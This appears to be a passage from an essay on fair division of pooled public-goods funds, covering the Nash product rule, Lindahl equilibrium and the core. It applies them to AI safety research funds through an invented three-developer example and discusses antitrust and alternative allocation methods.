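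Kroer and Peters proved that a Lindahl equilibrium for the slices gives a distribution in the core for the original projects if each contributor has enough useful slices to spend money on. Because the equilibrium is efficient, it fills earlier slices before later ones. It may not be a Lindahl equilibrium for the original projects, since a contributor can face different prices for two slices of the same project. This hardly matters to a fund whose main concern is that no group should want to leave. The larger difficulty is that contributors have to say how the value of further funding for each project falls as its budget grows, which is much harder than giving the project a single rating.

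### Projects that need each other

A contributor with linear utility who values two charities equally doesn't mind if one of them gets everything. Many donors would mind. In *Coordinating Charitable Donations*, Brandt and three co-authors study the opposite extreme, Leontief utility, in which only the worst-funded project counts:

uᵢ(δ) = the smallest value of δ(x)/vᵢ(x) among contributor i's acceptable projects.

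Here vᵢ(x) describes how much contributor i wants charity x to have relative to the other charities. If a contributor simply supports some charities and not others, every vᵢ(x) is 1 or 0, and the contributor's utility is the smallest amount that any supported charity receives.

Their example has a donor with $900 who supports charities A, B and C, and a donor with $100 who supports C and D. The best distribution depends entirely on which kind of utility they have:

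| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Linear utilities | Leontief utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts for all charities | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 750 and 500 | 250 and 250 |
| Each donor splits its money equally | 300 | 300 | 350 | 50 | 950 and 400 | 300 and 50 |
| Highest product, linear utility | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0 and 0 |
| Highest product, Leontief utility | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 900 and 400 | 300 and 100 |

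With linear utility, both donors are best off if everything goes to C, the one charity they both support. With Leontief utility, that would be the worst possible result for both. To find the best one, let A, B and C get t each and let D get the rest, 1,000 − 3t. The sum of logarithms,

900 × ln t + 100 × ln(1,000 − 3t),

is highest at t = 300. The first donor then pays for A, B and C, and the second puts all its money into D.

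The assumption also helps small charities. Suppose ten donors give $30 each. They all want the same common-disease charity to get twice as much as a rare-disease charity, but each has a different rare disease in mind. If they could name only one charity, as in the Italian tax scheme, the common disease would get all $300. If each split their own money two to one, the common disease would get $200 and each rare disease $10. Maximizing the Nash product gives $50 to the common disease and $25 to each rare one, the ratio every donor wanted.

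Brandt and his co-authors proved that exactly one distribution has the highest product under Leontief utility. It is also the only distribution that can be split among the donors so that none would do better by redirecting their own money. Donors could reach it without an organiser, because the overall split would converge to it if each donor repeatedly divided a monthly budget in the best way given what the others had just done.

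With Leontief utility, no donor or group of donors can gain by lying about their preferences. A donor with linear utility gains by hiding its interest in a project that others will fund anyway. But a donor's Leontief utility depends only on the worst-funded project it supports, and hiding a project reduces that project's funding and may make it the worst-funded. If the first donor claimed not to support C, it would put $450 each into A and B, and the second donor would split its $100 between C and D. The first donor's utility would fall from 300 to 50.

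These results are far better than anything possible with linear utility, but they depend on a strong assumption. A donor with Leontief utility gains nothing from an extra $1 million for one project unless funding for the others rises in proportion. The organiser also can't tell from a list of approved projects which kind of utility the contributors have. The table shows how much contributors would lose if the organiser guessed wrong.

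### Utilities that scale with the budget

Most contributors probably fall between these extremes. They would like to spread money over several projects, but would still welcome more for just one. An example is the utility (√a + √b)², where a and b are the amounts that two projects receive. Each extra dollar for project a adds less utility than the last, but doubling the funding of both projects doubles the utility.

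Suppose contributors 1 and 2 pay $1 each and contributor 1 values only project a. The Nash product rule then divides the $2 as follows:

| Utility of contributor 2 | To a | To b |
|---|---|---|
| a + b (linear) | 2.00 | 0 |
| (√a + √b)² | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| The smaller of a and b (Leontief) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In November 2025, Tao and Zheng proved that the Nash product and Lindahl equilibrium coincide for all utilities that are concave and scale with the budget. Concave means that the average of two distributions gives at least the average of their utilities, and scaling with the budget means that doubling every project's funding doubles the utility. Earlier proofs covered only special cases, such as linear and Leontief utility.

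Their proof uses the correspondence with markets for private goods, but for smooth utilities there is a shorter explanation. Let contributor i's price for a project be its payment times the project's marginal utility (what one more dollar there is worth to it), divided by its total utility. This is the same formula as in the linear case. The contributor's bill for the whole distribution is then

Cᵢ × (Σₓ δ(x) × marginal utility of x) / uᵢ(δ).

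If utility scales with the budget, the sum in brackets equals uᵢ(δ) by Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, so the bill equals the payment. For other utilities, the bill can be higher or lower than the payment.

In an example from Tao and Zheng, two contributors pay 0.5 each into a pool for two projects, which receive the amounts a and b. Contributor 1 has the utility 2a + b, and contributor 2 has the utility ln(a + 2b). The Lindahl equilibrium gives half of the pool to each project, but maximizing the product of their utilities gives about 15% to the first project and 85% to the second.

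Contributor 2 ranks distributions as it would with the utility a + 2b, because the logarithm of a larger number is larger. Personal prices depend only on these rankings, so the logarithm doesn't affect the equilibrium. It does affect which distribution has the highest product of utilities, because it changes the percentage by which contributor 2's utility rises or falls. Moving from the equal split to 15% and 85% lowers contributor 1's utility by 24% and raises contributor 2's by 52%, so the product rises. Without the logarithm, contributor 2's utility would rise by only 24%, and the equal split would have the higher product.

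An organiser can avoid this problem if each contributor's preferred mix of projects stays the same as the budget grows. For example, replacing ln(a + 2b) with a + 2b keeps contributor 2's ranking and produces a utility that scales with the budget. No such replacement works when a project has a funding cap, because its supporters want a different mix once the pool is large enough to fill it. This is why the Nash product and Lindahl equilibrium can give different allocations when projects have caps, even though capped utilities are concave.

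Tao and Zheng also limit how far apart the two solutions can be. If utilities are concave and equal zero when nothing gets funded, any Lindahl equilibrium reaches at least (1/e)^(1/e), or about 69%, of the highest possible geometric mean of utilities, weighted by payments. Their example shows that this limit can't be improved. When the two solutions differ, a fund that wants to keep its members has good reason to prefer the Lindahl equilibrium, because no group could make all its members better off by leaving with its money.

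### All-or-nothing projects

Some projects are worthless unless they get their full budget. Suppose two contributors pay $5 million each and want different facilities that cost $10 million each. Whichever facility the fund builds, one contributor gets nothing and the product of utilities is zero, so maximizing the product doesn't favor either one. Tossing a coin would make the problem linear again, because each contributor's expected utility rises in proportion to the chance that its facility is chosen. But one contributor would still have paid for the other's facility.

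Most research on this problem uses a simpler model, in which all projects cost the same and contributors only approve or reject them. A contributor's utility is the number of funded projects it approves. A set of projects is in the core if no group of contributors could use its share of the money to fund a different set in which every member of the group approves of more projects. As of September 2026, nobody knew whether the core always contains at least one set.

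It does exist for small groups. Goel and colleagues proved this for up to eight contributors who pay equal amounts. They credit Becker and co-authors with a proof, also from 2026, for up to seven contributors who may pay different amounts. They also cite a 2025 result by Peters that covers any number of contributors if the fund supports at most eight projects or chooses from at most 15.

The proof for eight contributors starts from a distribution in the core that allows partial funding, and then rounds it to a set of fully funded projects. This set is in the core if each contributor approves at least as many projects in it as their utility under partial funding, rounded down. For example, a contributor with a utility of 2.6 needs at least two approved projects. A group that wanted to leave would have to offer this contributor at least three, which is more than 2.6. The same applies to every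 member, so the group would already have wanted to leave the distribution with partial funding, which is impossible because that distribution is in the core. Goel and colleagues simplified the problem and then checked the remaining cases by computer.

For larger groups there are only approximate results. In 2022, Munagala and three co-authors showed how to round a Lindahl equilibrium so that, roughly speaking, no group could use its share to make every member more than 9.27 times as well off. At the time, nobody could compute the equilibrium efficiently, and the best practical method guaranteed a factor of 67.37. Kroer and Peters's program makes the 9.27 guarantee practical. An earlier result by Jiang and co-authors instead counts a group's objection only if the group is at least 32 times as large as its plan would normally require.

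A contributor would get little comfort from knowing that it could do at most nine times better elsewhere. More encouragingly, Goel and colleagues used a quick search method on real voting data and found sets of projects that are certain to be in the core. They conjecture that their method of certifying such sets can always succeed, which would settle the open question. But none of these exact results covers a fund whose projects have very different costs or whose contributors give graded values.

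### Projects that do harm

If a project can harm some contributors, as a new road can by bringing them noise, multiplying utilities may give absurd answers. A distribution that leaves two contributors with utilities of −3 each has a product of 9, so it would be ranked above one that gives them 1 and 2, which has a product of 2.

Multiplying costs doesn't help either. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) studies choices in which every option harms someone, such as where to put a landfill. The organiser picks one option or a lottery over several. Minimising the product of everyone's costs would spare one person completely, since the product is then zero however much the others suffer. Maximising it would tend to put burdens on the people who mind them most.

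The core is also hard to define for harmful projects. When projects are beneficial, a group can threaten to take its money and fund something else, but when they are harmful, a group that could choose freely would push the burden onto everyone else. Cookson and colleagues propose two replacements. One limits how much harm a dissenting group may cause to outsiders. The other assumes that if a group breaks away, the rest will respond in the way that is worst for that group.

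They then extend Lindahl equilibrium to harmful projects and prove that an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when no change would lower people's costs on average, with each person's change measured as a percentage of their current cost. An equilibrium always exists, but it can be very unfair. Suppose a landfill must go to one of two sites, with nine households near site 1 and one near site 2, and each household cares only about keeping it away from its own site. The only equilibrium in which everyone bears some risk gives site 1 a 90% chance of getting the landfill. Lowering that chance by one percentage point would cut the risk to each of the nine households by about 1.1%, or 10% in total, but raise the risk to the lone household by 10%, so the average change is zero. The more people a site would harm, the more likely it is to be chosen. If each household instead controlled a tenth of the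 probability and put it on the other site, site 1 would have only a 10% chance.

The theory works much better when any one party could take on the whole burden and spare all the others. An example is four departments sharing an unpleasant job that any one of them could do alone. Cookson and colleagues show that in such cases there is always an equilibrium in which everyone bears some cost, and that with n parties, nobody in any such equilibrium bears more than 1/n of their worst possible cost. These outcomes satisfy both versions of the core. For other cases, Cookson and colleagues propose a rule that first converts the problem into one about beneficial projects. This rule satisfies one version of the core, but when any one party could take on the whole burden, it does less well than the equilibrium.

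None of these theorems covers public projects that help some contributors and hurt others. Cookson and colleagues consider only harmful projects, and Tao and Zheng model beneficial and harmful projects separately. In 2017, Bogomolnaia and co-authors allowed for items that some people like and others dislike, but only for private goods, where an item that one person dislikes can go to someone who wants it.

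The Nash product can still give an answer if some distribution leaves every contributor with a utility above zero. Suppose two contributors pay $1 each. Project a is worth 1 per dollar to contributor 1 and −1 to contributor 2. Project b is worth nothing to contributor 1 and 2 per dollar to contributor 2. If a gets x, the product is

x × (2(2 − x) − x) = x(4 − 3x),

which is highest when a gets 67 cents and b gets $1.33. The personal prices for a are 1.5 and −0.5, so contributor 1 pays $1.50 for each dollar that goes to a, and 50 cents of this compensates contributor 2.

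That may be a reasonable way to compensate for harm, but the rule loses the guarantees that made it attractive. Contributor 1 gets a utility of 0.67 from the pool and could have got 1 by funding a alone. If b were worth nothing to contributor 2 either, no distribution could give both contributors a utility above zero. The product would then be highest, at zero, when the whole pool went to b, which neither of them values.

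## Could the rule divide a shared AI safety fund?

At least two funds already pool money from competing AI developers to pay for safety research, and both use reviewers rather than a formula to choose projects. Nobody appears to have published a plan to divide such a fund by the Nash product rule, so the three-developer example below applies the theory to invented figures.

### The funds that exist

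Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic backers: Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, and the McGovern and Packard foundations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the four companies founded, put the initial commitment at over $10 million in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the fund as a $12 million initiative. Neither document lists how much each backer paid, and an organiser would need those amounts to set the exponents.

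The Meridian Institute ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum's board has one executive from each of its six member companies, so the fund's largest contributors now help govern the body that manages it.

The first round of grants, in 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients the fund had approached itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the second gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, whom reviewers picked from over 100 proposals. That leaves less than $3 million of the $12 million, before running costs. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

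The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity proposals, describes the fund's second round. Evaluators judged each proposal on its likely impact, its feasibility, its relevance to the most advanced models, the team's qualifications and several other criteria. A project could last at most a year and cost at most $600,000. The fund also describes itself as independent of its funders and says that criticizing them won't disqualify a proposal.

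The $12 million fund is small by the standards of the companies behind it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has annual sales of more than $300 billion, so it takes in $12 million in less than half an hour. SEMATECH's maximum dues for a single chipmaker were $15 million a year, more than all eight backers of the AI Safety Fund put in together. Making the fund larger would do more for safety research than dividing $12 million better, but the Nash product rule can't enlarge the fund by itself.

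The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a larger pool, the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, several charities and public bodies from three countries. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute put the total at £27 million in February 2026, of which OpenAI provided £5.6 million. If each backer's payment set its exponent in the product of utilities, OpenAI would have about a fifth of the total weight. Instead, the institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, and expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. The institute planned a second round for the summer, but later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

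### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint body that could collect much more money. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing The Information). They had apparently not launched it by early December 2026. They are basing it on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

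The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised the president against the idea (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meanwhile, in early December, a White House task force gave developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a new regulator for advanced AI.

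The companies have not published a budget for the authority or a formula for dues. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed the authority in July 2026, wrote that its funding would need to be substantial and would probably come mostly from industry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his proposal and also the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, who accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel".

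Most of the authority's work would be testing and standard-setting, which members can't divide according to their preferences. But if it also had a research budget, companies that pay different amounts and want different things would have to agree on how to spend it, which is the problem that drove members out of SEMATECH.

### Three developers and three projects

Suppose three developers pay $6 million, $3 million and $1 million into a research fund. Project x would develop ways to detect deceptive behaviour in any AI model. Project a would improve monitoring for models that run only on their developer's own servers. Project b would develop safeguards that still work after someone has downloaded and modified a model.

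| Developer | Payment | Accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a and x |
| 2 | 3 | b and x |
| 3 | 1 | b |

(All figures for this example are in millions of dollars.)

Each developer's utility is the amount that goes to projects it accepts. Moving money from a to x costs developer 1 nothing and helps developer 2, so an efficient distribution gives nothing to a. Developer 2 then benefits from the whole pool, however x and b share it. With b = 10 − x, the rule maximises

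6 × ln x + 3 × ln 10 + 1 × ln(10 − x),

which is highest when 6/x = 1/(10 − x). That gives $8.57 million to x and $1.43 million to b. The scores confirm it: x scores 6/8.57 + 3/10 = 1, b scores 3/10 + 1/1.43 = 1, and a scores only 6/8.57 = 0.7.

Developer 1 gives its whole payment to x, and developer 3 gives all of its payment to b. Developer 2 pays $2.57 million to x and $0.43 million to b, so no developer pays for anything it rejects.

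Now suppose there is no pool, and each developer splits its money evenly between the projects it accepts. Developer 1 gives 3 each to a and x, developer 2 gives 1.5 each to b and x, and developer 3 gives 1 to b.

| | a | x | b | Utility of 1 | Utility of 2 | Utility of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool, even splits | 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Nash product rule | 0 | 8.57 | 1.43 | 8.57 | 10 | 1.43 |

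The pool makes developers 1 and 2 better off, but developer 3 loses more than 40% of its utility. Developer 2 used to give $1.5 million to b. Under the rule it gives b less than a third of that, because developer 2 is equally happy with x and b, and developer 1's much larger exponent shifts the money towards x.

Developer 3 could therefore ask the others to treat the even splits as the fallback. To leave developer 1 with at least 7.5 and developer 3 with at least 2.5, the organiser must give exactly 7.5 to a and x together and 2.5 to b. For the outcome to be efficient, all of the 7.5 must go to x. This is the only efficient outcome that harms nobody, and the entire gain goes to developer 2, whose utility rises from 7 to 10. Nash's formula can't identify it, because no distribution makes all three developers better off, so the product of their gains is zero whenever nobody is harmed.

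Developer 3 is not obviously entitled to this fallback. Developer 2 values a dollar equally in either of the projects it accepts, so without a pool it might have given everything to x, leaving b with $1 million, or everything to b, leaving b with $4 million. The rule leaves developer 3 worse off only if developer 2 would have given b more than $0.43 million on its own. Nobody can verify what a company would have done, and if the fallback affects the division, developer 3 has a reason to exaggerate what it would have received and developer 1 has a reason to dispute it.

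Developer 3 also has little bargaining power. If it refused to join and gave its $1 million directly to b, the other two could pool their $9 million and spend it all on x. Developer 2's utility would still be 10, developer 1's would rise from 8.57 to 9, and developer 3's would fall from 1.43 to 1. Developer 1 would therefore prefer developer 3 to stay out. A fund that wants small developers as members may need an open membership rule, because its largest contributor could gain by excluding them.

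### Would they pay in?

Given that the pool exists, each developer gains by paying. The next table shows what each would get if it paid nothing while the other two paid in full.

| Developer | Payment | Utility if it pays nothing | Utility if it pays | Gain per dollar paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 8.57 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Developer 2 has the weakest reason to join because the others would fund what it likes anyway. It gains exactly the guaranteed minimum, so it will stay out if a dollar it keeps is worth even slightly more to it than a dollar of research.

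Developer 2's departure can then drive the others out. Suppose all three developers value a dollar of their own cash at 1.2 and either pay in full or pay nothing. Developer 2 gets 10 by paying and 7 + 3.6 = 10.6 by keeping its money, so it leaves. In the smaller pool, developer 1 gets 6 for its $6 million and developer 3 gets 1 for its $1 million. Both would now do better to keep their cash, although they were willing to pay while developer 2 was a member.

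The figure of 7 assumes that developer 1's money all goes to x after developer 2 has left. But developer 1 alone has no preference between x and a. If the organiser broke this tie by splitting the money equally, developer 2 would get only 4 by staying out, and its gain from paying would double to $2 per dollar. If the organiser gave all the money to a, developer 2 would get only 1 by staying out. Breaking ties against non-payers leaves the members no worse off, so the organiser could credibly announce it in advance. But developer 2 could easily evade this rule, because paying even one dollar would give it an exponent above zero and break the tie in favour of x. The fund would therefore need a minimum fee, as SEMATECH had.

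### When the shared project fills up

Now suppose x can use only $5 million. The highest product of utilities within the cap then gives $2.5 million each to a and b. The program that Kroer and Peters devised for capped projects gives a slightly more and b slightly less:

| With x capped at 5 | a | x | b | Utility of 1 | Utility of 2 | Utility of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest product | 2.50 | 5 | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 2.50 |
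| Kroer and Peters's program | 2.78 | 5 | 2.22 | 7.78 | 7.22 | 2.22 |

To find the second row, let p be the part of x's budget that developer 1 pays. Developer 1 then has 6 − p left for a. Developer 2 pays the other 5 − p of x's budget and has p − 2 left for b, which gets p − 1 in all. The program's sum is highest when

(5 − p)(p − 1) = p(p − 2),

so p is about 3.22.

The simpler method does no harm in this case, because its distribution is also a Lindahl equilibrium when nobody can ask for more of x than its cap. Developer 1 pays 70% of the cost of x, developer 2 pays 30%, and each is content at those prices. There are many other equilibria, and b can get anything from $1.79 million to $4 million depending on how the cost of x is divided. The program selects one equilibrium by a mathematical criterion that developer 3 would have no particular reason to accept, so an organiser should expect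 an argument about it.

The cap does more harm to the incentive to pay. If developer 2 paid nothing and the others filled x first, developer 2 would have a utility of 6, with 5 from x and 1 from b. Paying $3 million would raise its utility to 7.5 under the highest product and to 7.22 under the program, a gain of 50 or 41 cents per dollar. At least half of its money would replace what developer 1 was already willing to spend on x.

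### Influence follows money

The rule gives developer 1 six times the exponent of developer 3. Critics who suspect the largest companies of using safety to entrench themselves would not welcome this. Equal exponents would divide the pool equally between x and b, but developer 1 would then get a utility of 5 from a payment of 6, and would do better to leave and spend the 6 on x.

As a compromise, the fund could use the square root of each payment. That gives $7.10 million to x and $2.90 million to b, and developer 1 still gets more than it paid. But developer 1 could undo the change by paying through six subsidiaries, so the fund would have to police corporate structures. A large contributor with no allies would still get back less than it paid in.

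The usual alternative to weighting by money is a vote, which could be better or worse for small developers depending on how votes are allocated. If votes followed payments, developer 1 would have a majority and could direct the whole pool, whereas under the Nash product rule, developer 3 pays 10% of the pool and its only project gets 14%. With one vote each, developers 2 and 3 could spend everything on b, including the $6 million from developer 1, which has no use for b.

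### People who don't pay

Without the pool, project a got $3 million. With it, a gets nothing, because the only member that accepts a is just as happy with x. The rule counts only members' preferences, so a would get nothing even if it was the project that mattered most to hospitals or to small AI companies outside the fund.

A public body or charity can change this by paying in. Suppose a foundation adds $2 million and accepts only a. The rule then divides the $12 million as follows:

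| | a | x | b | Utility of 1 | Utility of 2 | Utility of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the foundation | 0 | 8.57 | 1.43 | 8.57 | 10 | 1.43 |
| With the foundation | 4.80 | 5.49 | 1.71 | 10.29 | 7.20 | 1.71 |

By contributing $2 million, the foundation gets $4.8 million spent on its project, because developer 1 also accepts a and doesn't mind where its money goes. Developer 2's utility falls from 10 to 7.2. Developer 2 still gets far more than the $3 million it put in, but it might object to a new member with this much influence. The AI Safety Fund's philanthropic backers would have the same kind of influence if their payments were used as exponents.

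This answer depends on the foundation knowing what the public needs, and on someone being willing to pay on behalf of people who can't. It also does nothing for developers outside the fund, whose position under the standards authority's plans is already uncertain. According to 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority's founders have not settled who may join, and they don't expect Meta or many open-source developers to face its first evaluations.

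### Projects that help a rival

Developers compete, so shared research that helps one company may hurt another. Suppose developer 1 realises that x would also help developer 2 take customers from developer 1. Let v be the value to developer 1 of a dollar spent on x, after subtracting that loss. A dollar spent on a is still worth 1 to developer 1.

| Value of x to developer 1 | a | x | b | Utility of 2 |
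|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 0 | 8.57 | 1.43 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 5.83 | 1.67 | 7.50 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6 |
| 0.25 or less | 6.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 4 |

If rivalry leads developer 1 to discount x by up to 30%, the allocation doesn't change, because x is still the best way for developers 1 and 2 to pool their contributions. Beyond that point, funding for x falls quickly. Once developer 1 values x no more than a quarter as much as a, it funds only a and the other two fund only b, so x gets nothing even though developer 2 values it as much as before. Developer 3 gains from the rivalry because b is the only other project that developer 2 accepts.

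Rivalry also gives developer 1 a new way to gain from misreporting. If x is really worth 0.75 to it, an honest report gives it a utility of 6.43. If it claims that x is worth 0.5, it gets 4 from a and 3 from x, for a total of 7. The others would struggle to prove that it had exaggerated its commercial loss, because that loss depends on plans that only developer 1 can see.

An organiser can reduce the problem by choosing which projects are eligible. Tests for biological weapons knowledge give nobody much commercial advantage, whereas a method that makes models more reliable may be worth a lot to whichever company can apply it fastest. Many of the AI Safety Fund's grants are of the first kind. For example, its grantee SecureBio built a test of how well AI models can troubleshoot virology experiments.

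### Putting numbers on research

Developers don't know what a research project is worth before someone has done it. Two honest teams at the same company might rate a proposal very differently, so a company could choose its rating strategically and easily claim it was honest.

Approvals are easier to give than ratings, and in the original three-developer example no developer can gain by misreporting which projects it accepts. Developer 2 already benefits from every dollar. If developer 1 claimed to accept only a, its utility would fall from 8.57 to 6. If developer 3 pretended not to accept b, it would lose everything it gets from that project. This result is specific to the example, and larger funds offer more opportunities for lying.

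But approvals don't show how strongly a company prefers one option to another. Developer 2 might value x ten times as much as b and still approve both. Asking it to rate them would reveal this only if it had no reason to exaggerate.

A developer's assessment of a project's merits is also valuable, because its engineers know where the most advanced models fail. The fund could ask these engineers for written technical reviews and keep the reviews separate from the company's preferences. A company could still slant its reviews, but it would have to give reasons that independent experts could challenge.

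### Would a joint fund be legal?

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and cooperation on AI safety is already being challenged in court. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports the claim that this could harm paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver.

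The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and argue for structured safety talks instead.

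A research fund, by contrast, pays for more research and doesn't require anyone to delay a product. Under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition rather than automatically condemn the research, and ventures that notify the authorities face smaller damages if they lose a lawsuit. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the competition lawyer Miller likewise argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

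A fund could still get into trouble if members agreed to cut their own safety research and rely on the pool, because that would be an agreement not to compete on safety. The rule also requires information that rivals shouldn't exchange. A company's ratings reveal its research priorities and perhaps its weaknesses, so an independent organiser should collect them in confidence and publish only the distribution.

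Even published totals can reveal a member's preferences when there are few members. Suppose developer 1 knows the payments and knows that developer 3 accepts only b. If developer 2 also accepted only b, only developer 1's money could fund a and x, and b would get $4 million. Since the published figure for b is $1.43 million, developer 1 can infer that developer 2 also values x. Publishing results only for broad research areas would reveal less than publishing them for individual projects.

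### Other ways to divide the money

The three-developer example, without the cap, gives a rough comparison of the alternatives:

| Method | a | x | b | Utility of 1 | Utility of 2 | Utility of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product rule | 0 | 8.57 | 1.43 | 8.57 | 10 | 1.43 |
| Everything to the project with the most money behind it | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional utilitarian rule, counting dollars | 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
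| Conditional utilitarian rule, counting developers | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Quadratic funding, scaled to the pool | 1.8 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 3.0 |

The conditional utilitarian rule sends each developer's money to whichever of its accepted projects has the most support. If support is measured in dollars, developer 2's money goes to x. If it is measured by the number of developers, x and b tie with two supporters each, so developer 2's payment is split equally between them. The resulting division is the one that leaves nobody worse off than with even splits. Counting developers encourages companies to pose as several developers, but for a fund with three or four members that everyone knows, this simple rule does about as well as the Nash product.

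**Quadratic funding.** Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed this method in 2018 for communities with many small donors. Donors choose how much to give to each project, and an outside funder tops up each project so that its total equals

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where cᵢ is what donor i gave to it. Broad support therefore attracts more matching money than one large gift.

Unlike the Nash product rule, quadratic funding also addresses how much people give. A further dollar from donor i raises F by √F/√cᵢ. The donor stops giving when this increase times the donor's marginal benefit from the fund equals 1, so √cᵢ equals that marginal benefit times √F. The √cᵢ sum to √F, so the donors' marginal benefits must sum to 1, which is Samuelson's condition. In the earlier example, where the fund is worth 10·ln(G) to each of four developers, each would give $2.5 million, the same as when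 they decide alone, but the fund would reach the efficient $40 million.

The other $30 million has to come from the outside funder, and no AI safety fund seems to have one that generous. The row in the table assumes that the developers keep splitting their money evenly and that the organiser scales the totals down to the $10 million available. This is inefficient because a still gets money that would do more good in x. Quadratic funding is also much easier to manipulate. If developer 1 gave its $3 million for a through ten subsidiaries, the formula would count it as $30 million. Such splitting doesn't affect the Nash product rule, so that rule is the safer choice for large companies with many legal entities.

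**Bargaining between moral theories.** In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply Nash's solution to the choices of someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as parties that bargain over what to do, each weighted by the person's degree of belief in it. Like companies rating research, the theories have no common unit of value, but Nash's solution doesn't need one.

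Their approach keeps the fallback, which the rule for pools sets at zero. One candidate for the fallback is a lottery that picks one theory to decide alone, with each theory's chance equal to its weight. If the three developers' weights equal their shares of the pool and ties are broken evenly, the lottery gives expected amounts of $3 million to a, $4.5 million to x and $2.5 million to b. The even splits give the same amounts, so bargaining from the lottery would again give $7.5 million to x and $2.5 million to b.

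A fund could use such a lottery as its fallback without asking what companies would have done on their own. This would protect developer 3 here, but it would complicate the formula, and the theorems about decomposability and minimum returns would no longer apply, because Brandl and colleagues proved them for a fallback of zero. The bargaining approach can also give different answers depending on whether the parties settle choices one at a time or together. A fund that makes grants every year would have to decide whether a developer that concedes in one round can expect something in return in the next.

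**Several recommenders.** The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grantmaker, combines separate judgements about what to fund. In its 2025 round, an organisation's recommended funding was the sum of recommendations from three tracks and from a calculated average recommender, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The round also introduced pledges to match outside donations at a set rate. Adding up recommendations gives a project with one strong supporter a chance, much as decomposability does, but it doesn't identify projects that several funders could support together in place of their favourites. The Nash product rule's gains come from funding such projects.

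**A grant committee.** A committee can read the proposals, which none of the formulas can do. It can tell a good experiment from a bad one, ask applicants to revise a budget and consider people who don't contribute. It can also easily handle projects that need a full grant or nothing. The AI Safety Fund's second-round grants averaged about $470,000 under a ceiling of $600,000. Nearly every project therefore had a cap, so the theorems for linear utility would not apply to a choice among them.

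But a committee gives contributors no comparable guarantee about their money, and the companies that left SEMATECH had none either. A committee would also struggle to stay independent if contributors controlled the grants. The AI Safety Fund accepts proposals from critics of its funders, but if contributors' approvals decided every grant, a study that embarrassed all the companies would get nothing unless a philanthropic backer approved it.

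The two methods could be combined, with contributors using the Nash product rule to divide the pool among broad areas and independent reviewers choosing the projects within each area. The AI Safety Fund's second round had four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. Its eight backers would need to give 32 ratings, instead of more than 800 if they rated individual proposals. Caps would also matter less. If all 100 or so proposals had asked for as much as the winners received, they could have absorbed about $47 million, nine times what the round paid out, although a single area might still reach its cap.

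Contributors would know that their money went to areas they value, and a company could not block a particular study by refusing to approve it. It could still refuse to support a whole area in which its models had done badly, such as tests for deceptive behaviour. The other contributors could still fund that area, but only with their own money.
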